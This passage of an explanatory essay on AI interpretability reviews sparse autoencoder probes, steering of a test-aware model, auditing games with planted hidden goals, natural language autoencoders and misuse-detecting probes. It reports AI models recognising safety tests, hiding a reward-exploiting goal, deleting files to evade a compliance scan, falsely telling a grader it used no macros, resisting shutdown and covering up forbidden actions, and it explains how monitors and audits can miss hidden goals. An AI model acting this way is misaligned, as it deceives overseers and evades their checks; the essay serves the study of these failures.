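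| What the probe could use | Result |
|---|---|
| The full activation | Nearly perfect, including on unfamiliar prompts |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Did well on familiar prompts, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| The autoencoder's rewritten version of the activation | Significantly worse than the full activation on unfamiliar prompts |

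The team suspected that its autoencoders' training data contained too little conversation, so it trained them further on chats. This closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders' features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before comparing the probes. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this biased the comparison against the autoencoders, because the ordinary probes might otherwise have learned the formatting instead of the intent.

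### A test on 113 datasets

A month earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025; senior author Nanda) had addressed the same question for a much wider range of tasks. The researchers collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

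The researchers asked whether adding autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods would help someone who chooses the best method for each dataset using validation data, then evaluates it on held-out test data. With plenty of balanced data, this person would choose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would fall slightly.

They had expected this, since a method whose advantage is meaningful features has little to add when the dataset is large and clean. So they made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer far more common than the other, and mislabeling up to half the training examples. Autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. In the mislabeling tests, the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, a standard probe, because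 they could not use corrupted validation data to pick the best method.

The researchers also tested the probes on altered prompts from eight datasets, where the autoencoder probes often generalised worse. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single autoencoder feature scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. Although the feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms", it responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one.

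Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why they could not reproduce it. When both kinds of probe read only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each prompt, the autoencoder probes did better than ordinary ones on 2.2 per cent of datasets. That rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, as Anthropic's had. It fell to 8.7 per cent once the ordinary probes could also read the whole prompt, using a method suited to them, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparison with a weak baseline. In a follow-up post, Kantamneni and Engels described a pattern in which early promising results disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

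The study also tested whether better reconstruction had made the method more useful. Across eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance improved slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Kantamneni and Engels concluded in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

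### What the failures say about complete understanding

These results are strong evidence against using the autoencoders of 2024 to detect a concept that we can already name and find examples of. They count less clearly against the hope of decomposing a model completely. In an exchange with Nanda, Sam Marks said that even a perfect decomposition might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues mention the same possibility among their limitations.

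This objection doesn't apply to every result. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the activations as rewritten by the autoencoder. The probe could use all the numbers, but it still did worse than a probe trained on the original activations. If the autoencoder had captured everything, the two probes should have performed about equally. The result suggests that this autoencoder's dictionary was incomplete and lost information about harmful intent.

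Nanda told Marks that the probing results alone would not have changed his mind as much. Researchers had also found sparse autoencoders disappointing for removing knowledge from models, and the few clear successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. Nanda's team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and said the field had probably over-invested in them, but kept them as a tool.

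Sparse autoencoders remained good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. For example, they helped researchers find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and helped extract a hidden goal from a model organism. Simpler methods can sometimes do this too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an autoencoder feature to discover that a well-known grammar dataset had many wrong labels, then found that logistic regression picked out the same kind of errors. The autoencoder feature still classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately.

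Marks had long doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability would be much more valuable than a vague, approximate kind. He thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. On that view, the failure to build a complete dictionary of features was no great loss, though Marks acknowledged that it was a serious setback for people who had hoped to check every feature for danger.

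### From one method to the whole programme

In July 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Nanda. By Wiblin's summary, Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead", because technical and practical barriers would keep researchers from deeply and reliably understanding AIs before competition pushed companies to deploy systems at or above human level. Nanda said that no field of safety research should expect to provide certainty, and that even a moderately reliable way to find deceptive AIs would be very helpful alongside other safeguards. Wiblin raised the worry that if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, the deception could be in the other 10 per cent.

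On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced the change described earlier. The team said it was giving up in a strict technical sense, but it did not call for ambitious work to stop. It described that work as one bet among several and argued that an additional researcher would usually do more good elsewhere.

Others stayed with the ambitious programme. Gao, writing for himself and not for OpenAI, published the case for full understanding four days after the announcement. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reported that most neurons in large language models are legible after all. In a preliminary check of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Not Boring's newsletter *Weekly Dose of Optimism #215* quotes him as expecting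 researchers to solve ambitious interpretability "by the time we need it most". In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the work solid and important but in some ways overstated. He quoted an observer who said that Gao and other interpretability researchers were calling it merely "fine".

Anthropic's team changed course despite Cammarata's result. In December 2026 Lindsey set out the team's shorter-term priorities, which still left room for some basic science, including research on how models think and generalise.

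### The reasons the teams gave

Google DeepMind's disappointment with ambitious work went beyond sparse autoencoders. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate and make the result misleading. Larger autoencoders find concepts that smaller ones had left in the approximation error, so the error is not just noise. Models that use tools and reason at length are even more complicated, because each step depends on earlier outputs that are partly random. Researchers can build more interpretable networks, but the team saw no sign that doing so would become cheap enough for the most capable models.

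These obstacles make complete understanding harder to achieve, but people may still need it. Someone who thinks they do could see the obstacles as a reason to slow AI development. One commenter on the announcement made roughly this argument, saying that if there is too little time to do the real work, researchers should consider campaigning for more.

The team was more hopeful about newer models, which behave in ways that earlier ones did not. Researchers had discussed evaluation awareness for years but had hardly observed it before 2025. They can now study it directly, along with reward hacking and signs of scheming. The team found some evaluation awareness in transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, where the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". Nanda said this kind of research had been impossible a year earlier. Richer behaviour gives researchers more to study with partial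 tools, but it also makes the models harder to explain completely.

The team also considered time, since it thought AGI might arrive within two to five years. Wiblin's summary of Nanda's position depended even more on urgency, because it was about whether researchers could finish before companies deployed very capable systems.

Anthropic was responding more to problems it already had. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey wrote that the company increasingly needed to find the causes of such incidents and explain them publicly. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and studying its internals may help them find out.

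Lindsey's other concern was that people may become less able to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the 2025 interview, Nanda called readable reasoning extraordinarily convenient but fragile, and his team had relied on it to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown. As written reasoning becomes less dependable, the case for examining activations gets stronger.

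This does not mean that people must understand the activations completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial tool that was one of Anthropic's responses. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the old problem with reconstruction scores remains. The team therefore checked its findings with other methods and tested whether the tool could help find faults in a deliberately misaligned model.

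### The beliefs Google DeepMind calls load-bearing

A section of the December 2025 announcement lists two beliefs that the team's approach depends on. The first is that making AGI go well is the team's main priority, and the second is that its work should pay off within about ten years.

Google DeepMind's team bases its argument mainly on a general view of research. It thinks that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers move faster when they can tell whether a step has worked. The year spent on sparse autoencoders seemed to confirm this view. The team says it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, and would follow roughly the same approach with other practical goals. It also says that even people who only want to understand networks should test their insights on objective tasks.

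A critic in the comments rejected that view, arguing that people who make the most important discoveries can rarely say in advance how those discoveries will be used. Newton or Darwin, the critic said, would have done badly if they had considered only plans with results due in ten years. A defender of the team's approach replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team concedes that open-ended research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to pursue it, though its members disagree about how large that part should be.

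Neither premise is about whether people can recover from AI's mistakes, so someone could accept both and still believe that the first serious failure will be irrecoverable.

### Whether proxy tasks assume recoverable mistakes

The team may still be relying on the assumption that mistakes are recoverable without having stated it. One way to check is to suppose that failure would be final and see whether the team's choice still makes sense. In an invented example, the chance of such a failure is 20 per cent. Partial tools would reduce it by 3 percentage points, to 17 per cent. Complete understanding would reduce it by 18 points, to 2 per cent, but has only a 10 per cent chance of being ready in time, so the expected reduction is 1.8 points. Partial tools are the better choice, even though nobody could recover from the failure. If complete understanding had a 20 per cent chance of being ready,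 its expected reduction would be 3.6 points and it would be the better choice. The comparison depends on what each kind of research can achieve in time, which is the main subject of the team's argument.

Nanda's remarks about combining safeguards do not require the assumption that AI mistakes are recoverable either. Several imperfect safeguards can make a dangerous model less likely to get past all of them, but they do not make the consequences easier to reverse if one does.

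The method assumes that success on today's models will carry over to later ones. The team partly acknowledges this, saying it expects that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. A commenter thought the differences would matter more, because future systems will have more situational awareness and may be scheming. For example, researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of a confession for it to continue, but this may work only because current models do not resist it. The commenter proposed training model organisms that do resist and testing the method on those.

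If success on a proxy task does not carry over to the real goal, people have to discover this before it does serious damage. Google DeepMind's team tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could mislead them, and to change the task when it stops tracking the real goal. On current models, a mistake may waste a few weeks of work. The owners of the toy network could pass the proxy task of stopping guarded replies and learn about the sabotage rule only when a rare message triggered it. They could then choose a better task if the result was a small bug, but it might be too late if the code controlled something vital. Correcting a bad proxy therefore works only for errors that people find in testing or survive in use.

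The team comes closest to relying on mistakes being recoverable when it discusses problems that nobody can study well yet. It considers detecting deception in models that reason in numbers instead of words extremely important, but doesn't know what such models will look like. When proxy tasks are this limited, it usually recommends waiting for more capable models. Waiting makes sense if suitable models arrive while their failures are still survivable, and early enough for researchers to develop a method before more dangerous models follow. The team doesn't state this condition. It expects dangerous systems to resemble current ones, which makes it more plausible that researchers will have something useful to study, but not that they will have enough time.

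## What partial tools have found, fixed and missed

Google DeepMind's team wanted to judge interpretability by how well it performed on measurable tasks, and by the end of 2026 partial tools had produced results to examine. The team's main example was Anthropic's work on a model that recognised safety tests.

### Steering a model that recognised its tests

Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, researchers tested it in 100 invented scenarios that each offered a chance to misbehave unnoticed. In one, the model works for a company and has been giving the company's trade techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan will expose this, and that it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, reports that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios,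 while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11. But Sonnet 4.5 also remarked more than 80 per cent of the time that it seemed to be facing a test, so its perfect score may partly reflect its ability to spot tests.

To find out, the researchers collected 14 directions in the model's activations that might carry this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts that were identical except that one introduced a fictional scenario and the other a real one. The researchers subtracted the activations at the last token of the "real" prompts from those of the "fictional" prompts. Whatever the two prompts share should mostly cancel, leaving a direction that runs from "real" to "fictional". They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions in turn, at every token, while it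 worked through the scenarios.

Steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some directions also made it misbehave, usually in five or fewer of the 100 scenarios and never in more than 8 or 9. In the compliance scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete the files, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction that represents being tested. The refusal had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when its text doesn't mention one.

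A large enough push in any direction can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether the steering itself had caused the misbehaviour. They steered with ten random autoencoder features, which reduced talk of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence against general damage, but it is weaker for the prompt-pair vectors, because each had its own length, while the random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features. Google DeepMind reports that a prompt-pair vector worked best.

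Anthropic also could not rule out the earlier worry that a vector carried some idea of conduct along with the idea of a test, although the prompts in the pairs do not mention conduct. In the compliance transcript, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when these models misbehave unprompted. Steering may instead have weakened its reasoning, or led it to take every action the scenario offered.

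The 8 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave outside tests. It is roughly the highest of 14 results, and the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to make effects visible, both of which push the number up. But nobody knows how much recognition was left after steering, so the number could also be too low.

Steering had a weaker effect in other tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40 per cent of the time. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, the steered model went along with harmful instructions more often but did not pursue harmful goals of its own. None of these experiments made the finished model behave worse than Sonnet 4.

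Google DeepMind concluded that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment, but the system card supports only the milder claim that they had been measuring both. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thought that recognizing the tests was probably not the main reason for the model's better scores, because it had improved in situations it could not have told apart from ordinary use.

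Anthropic did not learn how recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. In 1,000 unsteered replies from an earlier version of the model, the activity of four suspect features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The company noted that the model need not be scheming, since noticing a test might remind it of its ethical principles. It recommended more realistic tests. The system card for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld full results from one group of scenarios because the model had so often recognised them as tests, according to an excerpt on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

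### A model with a planted goal

In an auditing game, researchers know the right answer because they planted the flaw themselves, whereas nobody knew it for Sonnet 4.5. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

When developers train a model to give answers people like, they often use a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers in place of a person. For the game, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this. They left the other five out of this second stage as a check. If the model exploited those too, that would suggest it had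 learned to seek high scores in general, rather than just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that could examine its weights and search its training data found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. This shows that access mattered, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result does not show which mattered more.

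Marks later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to interpretability in the game. He took this mainly as a sign that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised.

A human team can play the game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but AI agents can start afresh any number of times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent won 13 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many agents. Interpretability tools and data search were both important, but the agents' sparse autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents failed with an autoencoder trained on other text. The original autoencoder may therefore have worked as an indirect way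 to search the documents.

That would limit its use on a real flaw, which may come from a few scattered examples or from no particular document. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a hint that internals can help without such training. They planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it to resist questioning. One way around this resistance is to have the model continue a third-person text about an assistant's odd behaviour. This had produced relevant information in 11.4 per cent of samples from the original model, but it produced almost none from the Llama copy.

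The researchers then looked inside the copy with an autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents, and found a feature that became active wherever the model exploited an error. The feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and the researchers already knew the model's goal when they picked this one from the 20 most active. They did not run a game to test whether an auditor who didn't know the goal would have understood the feature.

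Models that don't hide their aims are easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones. The result is encouraging for a sample of five, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

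### Descriptions of activations in words

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, might find a hidden goal without the training data. Each uses three copies of the model under study. One copy stays unchanged and supplies activations. A second copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it. The third copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbaliser and the reconstructor together and score the result as

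variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

Their tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation.

A verbaliser can get a perfect score using a code that means nothing to people. Suppose it wrote "cabbage" for the toy network's average activation on test messages and "violin" for the average on ordinary messages. The reconstructor could learn the code and rebuild both averages perfectly, but a human reader would learn nothing about tests.

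To discourage such codes, the researchers first train both copies on summaries in which another Claude model guesses what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from this starting point. To check for codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so the useful information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

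The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to anything that affects the output. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 writes a second line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions already mention a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model writes the second. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in a description, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

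### Success and invention

The researchers then tried the tool on the Haiku 3.5 model with the planted goal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data found the goal in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor noticed chocolate in a recipe, ran the tool on the reply, and read a description that connected the chocolate to known errors in reward models.

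This largely answers the objection about searching the data, because the auditor had no data to search and the verbaliser's own training text did not include the invented documents. The verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, which had learned from those documents, but the same would be true in a real audit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same model had located the concept of reward-model errors. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to read. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not what linked them. The tool also didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the odd habits. It was no help when the auditor could search the early training data, where the invented documents turned up almost at once.

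A success rate of about 13.5 per cent can still be useful if auditors can repeat the attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.135)^16 ≈ 0.90.

The auditors would then have 16 reports, most of them wrong, and would need a way to identify the right one. A grader that has the answer does this in the game, but in a real audit people would have to test each proposed goal, for example by using it to predict habits nobody had yet noticed.

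The tool makes this harder by sometimes giving details that are not in the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside study, tested the version built for Opus 4.6 and found that about 64 per cent of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28 per cent of those about named people or things and 24 per cent of those about finer details. Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for themes and to confirm findings by other methods. Claims about what the model was thinking are harder to check than claims about the text, because there is no original to compare them with.

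The outside study showed that a tool can do well at rebuilding even when most of its statements are false. Its researchers trained the tool on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones. After training, 99.3 per cent of the tool's statements were implausible, yet it explained 68 per cent of the variance, nearly as much as the 70 per cent for a normally trained version. Even the normal version became less truthful during the later stage of training, with plausible statements falling from 21 to 7.6 per cent. One likely reason is that each description ends with a passage about the last word of the text, and this passage carries most of the information the reconstructor needs. A version trained on that passage alone explained 67 per cent of the variance.

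Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers had Claude work a love of Carthage into its summaries, mentions of Carthage fell to 0.6 per cent of descriptions within 200 training steps, probably because they took up space without helping the reconstructor. The study used a small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic's comparable setup, and Anthropic's larger tool made far fewer false statements. But the larger tool had a lower rebuilding score, 61 per cent, so a good score does not show that a description is true.

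The tool does give some evidence about the problem that began with Sonnet 4.5. When Opus 4.6 worked on coding tasks designed to tempt it into destructive actions, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned one. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, and below 1 per cent in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat these numbers as comparisons, not true rates, because they counted a reply if any of 50 sampled descriptions referred to a test. The numbers fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as they should if the measure is sound. In a blackmail scenario, however, the tool found less awareness than the model had stated openly.

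### Investigating unintended behaviour

Lindsey wants Anthropic's team to help explain incidents such as Claude's attacks on real computer systems. Pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview show what internal evidence can add to such an investigation.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain the switch, since the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In four transcripts with other languages, the descriptions also focused on the language early. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language, and they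 later found training data like this. The match is strong evidence for their explanation, though retraining the model without that data would test it most directly.

In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. To check this, the researchers estimated how much each internal feature had contributed to the reply, and found that the early answer had outweighed the tool's result.

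The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Two methods agree about where 491 came from, but the evidence that the model had no such plan is weaker, because it comes only from where one unreliable tool mentioned deception.

With Mythos Preview, internal evidence pointed the other way. A training task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. A person could see from the code that the line was false. According to the descriptions, the model was considering how to mislead its grader, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

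A small experiment on Opus 4.6 suggests that descriptions of this kind can identify something that affects behaviour. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions offered a reward for even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

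An attack on somebody's computer system would be harder to investigate than any of these examples. In a laboratory, researchers can swap vodka for champagne and run the model again. After a real incident, they might not be able to recreate the other computers involved. The tool also writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so reading every token becomes impractical in records longer than about 10,000 tokens, and investigators would have to choose which parts of a long session to examine. The laboratory cases show that internal evidence can distinguish a faulty habit from a possible intention to mislead, but not how well it would do so for a long attack.

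### Shutdown resistance explained from the outside

Some investigations don't require examining a model's internals. Google DeepMind's researchers read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and traced its resistance to shutdown to conflicting instructions. They correctly predicted that a clearer prompt would end the resistance.

A prediction like this is better evidence than an explanation that only sounds right, because the prediction could have been wrong. Google DeepMind recommends the same test for explanations of a model's internals. A researcher should be able to use such an explanation to name a small change that will alter the model's behaviour.

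The researchers changed only the prompt, not the model, so another prompt with conflicting instructions could bring the behaviour back, and people who deploy models write such prompts by accident. The result could also come from a weak tendency to avoid shutdown that a clear order overrides. To distinguish that from confusion, researchers could give the model conflicting instructions unrelated to shutdown and see whether it resolves them the same way.

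The method also depended on the model writing down what was influencing it, which Mythos Preview did not do when it added the false line to its code. Someone reading only its written reasoning would have seen the false statement but no sign of the thinking about a grader.

### Probes that monitor deployed models

Natural language autoencoders are too slow to monitor every conversation. Probes are fast because they reuse numbers the model already computes. Smith and colleagues found that their probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, and expected probes to be useful for low-compute monitoring of the most capable models.

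Their test of unfamiliar inputs was fairly narrow. It included two jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training, and the researchers had avoided long jailbreaks because they slowed the work. That omission matters because Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) reported that existing kinds of probe performed badly when moved from short inputs to long ones.

Smith and colleagues got their best results by scoring every token and keeping the highest score, but this method is likely to raise more false alarms on longer texts. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, a message of 100 tokens will cause one about 0.1 per cent of the time, and a document of 100,000 tokens about 63 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a short harmful passage may then be missed among thousands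 of harmless tokens.

Google DeepMind designed new probes that worked better on long inputs. The probes still needed varied training examples to work on other kinds of input, such as conversations with many turns and attacks adapted to the monitor. The work contributed to probes now used to detect misuse in public versions of Gemini.

Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when harmful requests are rare. If 100 of a million messages are harmful, a probe that catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 99 harmful messages and 9,999 harmless ones. A company that refused them all would block about a hundred harmless messages for each harmful one. But it could send the flagged messages, about 1 per cent of the total, to a slower and more expensive classifier. If that classifier has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of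 the probe's, the company would block 98 harmful messages and only about 100 harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built. It combines probes with separate classifier models. A first stage that uses little computing power screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The system needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran the full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how well its probes would work alone.

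Training data is easier to get for misuse probes than for hidden-goal probes, because developers can write or collect thousands of harmful requests. To train a probe for a hidden goal, they would first need examples of a model pursuing that goal. They could get these from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have such a goal, but a probe trained on a planted goal might not recognise one that arose in ordinary training.

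### Finding, explaining and removing a flaw

Recovering from a mistake requires finding the flaw, explaining it and removing it, and success at one does not make up for failure at another. Finding a flaw means establishing that it exists. Explaining it means identifying a cause well enough to predict what will happen when the cause changes. Removing it means changing the model so that the flaw does not come back in situations nobody tested.

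| Case | Found | Explained | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test recognition in Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, and steering showed that it affected some scores | In part, since the mechanism is unknown | No, and the next model recognised tests too |
| Planted goal in Haiku 3.5 | By three of four human teams and a minority of AI attempts | Yes, when auditors won | The game did not ask for this |
| Wrong language in Opus 4.6 | Yes, from the replies | Yes, with strong evidence from training data | Faulty data is something developers can correct |
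| Ignored tool result in Opus 4.6 | Yes, from the replies | The arithmetic, yes, but the motive is less certain | Not shown by the explanation |
| Shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, from its actions | Probably, by conflicting instructions | For one prompt, with the model unchanged |
| Misuse of deployed models | Yes, for kinds of request the probes learned | No | No, but the monitor can block a request |

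Most of the unplanned flaws were visible in what the models wrote or did. Researchers noticed the wrong language, the unreported disagreement and the resistance to shutdown without looking at activations. Internal tools were most useful for explaining a model's behaviour afterwards and for detecting test awareness that the model had not mentioned.

The evidence is weakest for the removal of bad behaviour. Developers can often make a behaviour rarer by retraining, but they may not know what else the retraining changed. During Sonnet 4.5's training, the "fake or suspicious content" feature became more active on the scenarios meant to tempt the model, and suppressing it made misbehaviour more common. Anthropic concluded that the feature's growth was probably part of the reason the model's scores had improved, so some of the apparent removal was probably the model getting better at recognising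 tests.

Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. These cases do not settle the matter. Researchers had planted the concealed goal that auditors uncovered, and the auditors knew the model was suspect. Nobody in these cases found a lasting hidden goal that had arisen by itself and left no trace in behaviour. The models may have had none, or the tools may have missed it.

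## What complete understanding would provide that partial tools do not

When auditors find no hidden goals in a model, it may have none, or their tools may have missed them. Only a search of the whole model could show which is true, and this is the best-known reason for wanting a complete account of it. Supporters of ambitious interpretability also hope that such an account would distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, show when a fix will stop working, apply to future models, and provide signals that stay reliable when developers optimise against them. These benefits require very different amounts of understanding.

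### Ruling out a hidden goal

To rule out a hidden goal, an auditor has to account for everything in the model that could contain one, whereas finding a hidden goal takes only one good clue, such as chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong.

Suppose a bank uses a small network to approve transfers. The network has 100 units, each of which adds a number to a score, and the bank sends the money if the score is above zero. Researchers work out what 95 of the units do. One raises the score for old accounts, another lowers it for unusually large sums, and so on. The other five have added almost nothing on any transfer the researchers have tried, but one of them follows this rule:

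output = 50 × max(0, p + q + r − 2)

Here p is 1 if the amount ends in 37 pence, q is 1 if the recipient's name starts with Q, and r is 1 if the customer sends the money between 3.00 and 3.15 am. Each is otherwise 0. If only one or two conditions hold, the output is 0. If all three hold, it is 50, which is enough to approve any transfer.

Say each condition holds for one transfer in 100, independently of the others, so that all three hold for one in a million. If the researchers test 100,000 transfers, the chance that they never see the rule act is

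(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90.

Their account of the 95 units will probably predict the network's decisions almost perfectly in every test. But if the bank handles five million transfers a day, the rule will apply about five times a day, and a thief who knows about it can use it whenever they want.

An explanation of a language model may similarly predict its outputs well while leaving much of the model unexplained. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, an online thread about interpretability, one contributor guessed that someone could destroy 95 per cent of GPT-4's circuits without changing its outputs very much, because the other 5 per cent might get most of the common cases roughly right.

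An account of 95 units is still worth having. Suppose the researchers started out thinking there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden rule, equally likely to be in any of the 100 units. Once they have explained 95 and found nothing, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 0.012,

or about 1 per cent. The trouble is that the units people fail to explain are not a random sample. If a hidden rule had a 60 per cent chance of being among the five most obscure units, the same work would leave a 13 per cent chance that it exists. A model that had learned to conceal its goals would push that figure up further.

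Researchers could also limit what the unexplained units can do. If the five units together never add more than 0.1 on ordinary transfers, the bank can cap their combined contribution at 0.1. Hardly any decisions would change, and the rule could no longer get a transfer approved when the other units count clearly against it. Google DeepMind's team would accept this kind of bound in place of an explanation. It is harder to apply to a language model, because the model's messy rules of thumb contribute to its performance and its later layers can amplify a small difference.

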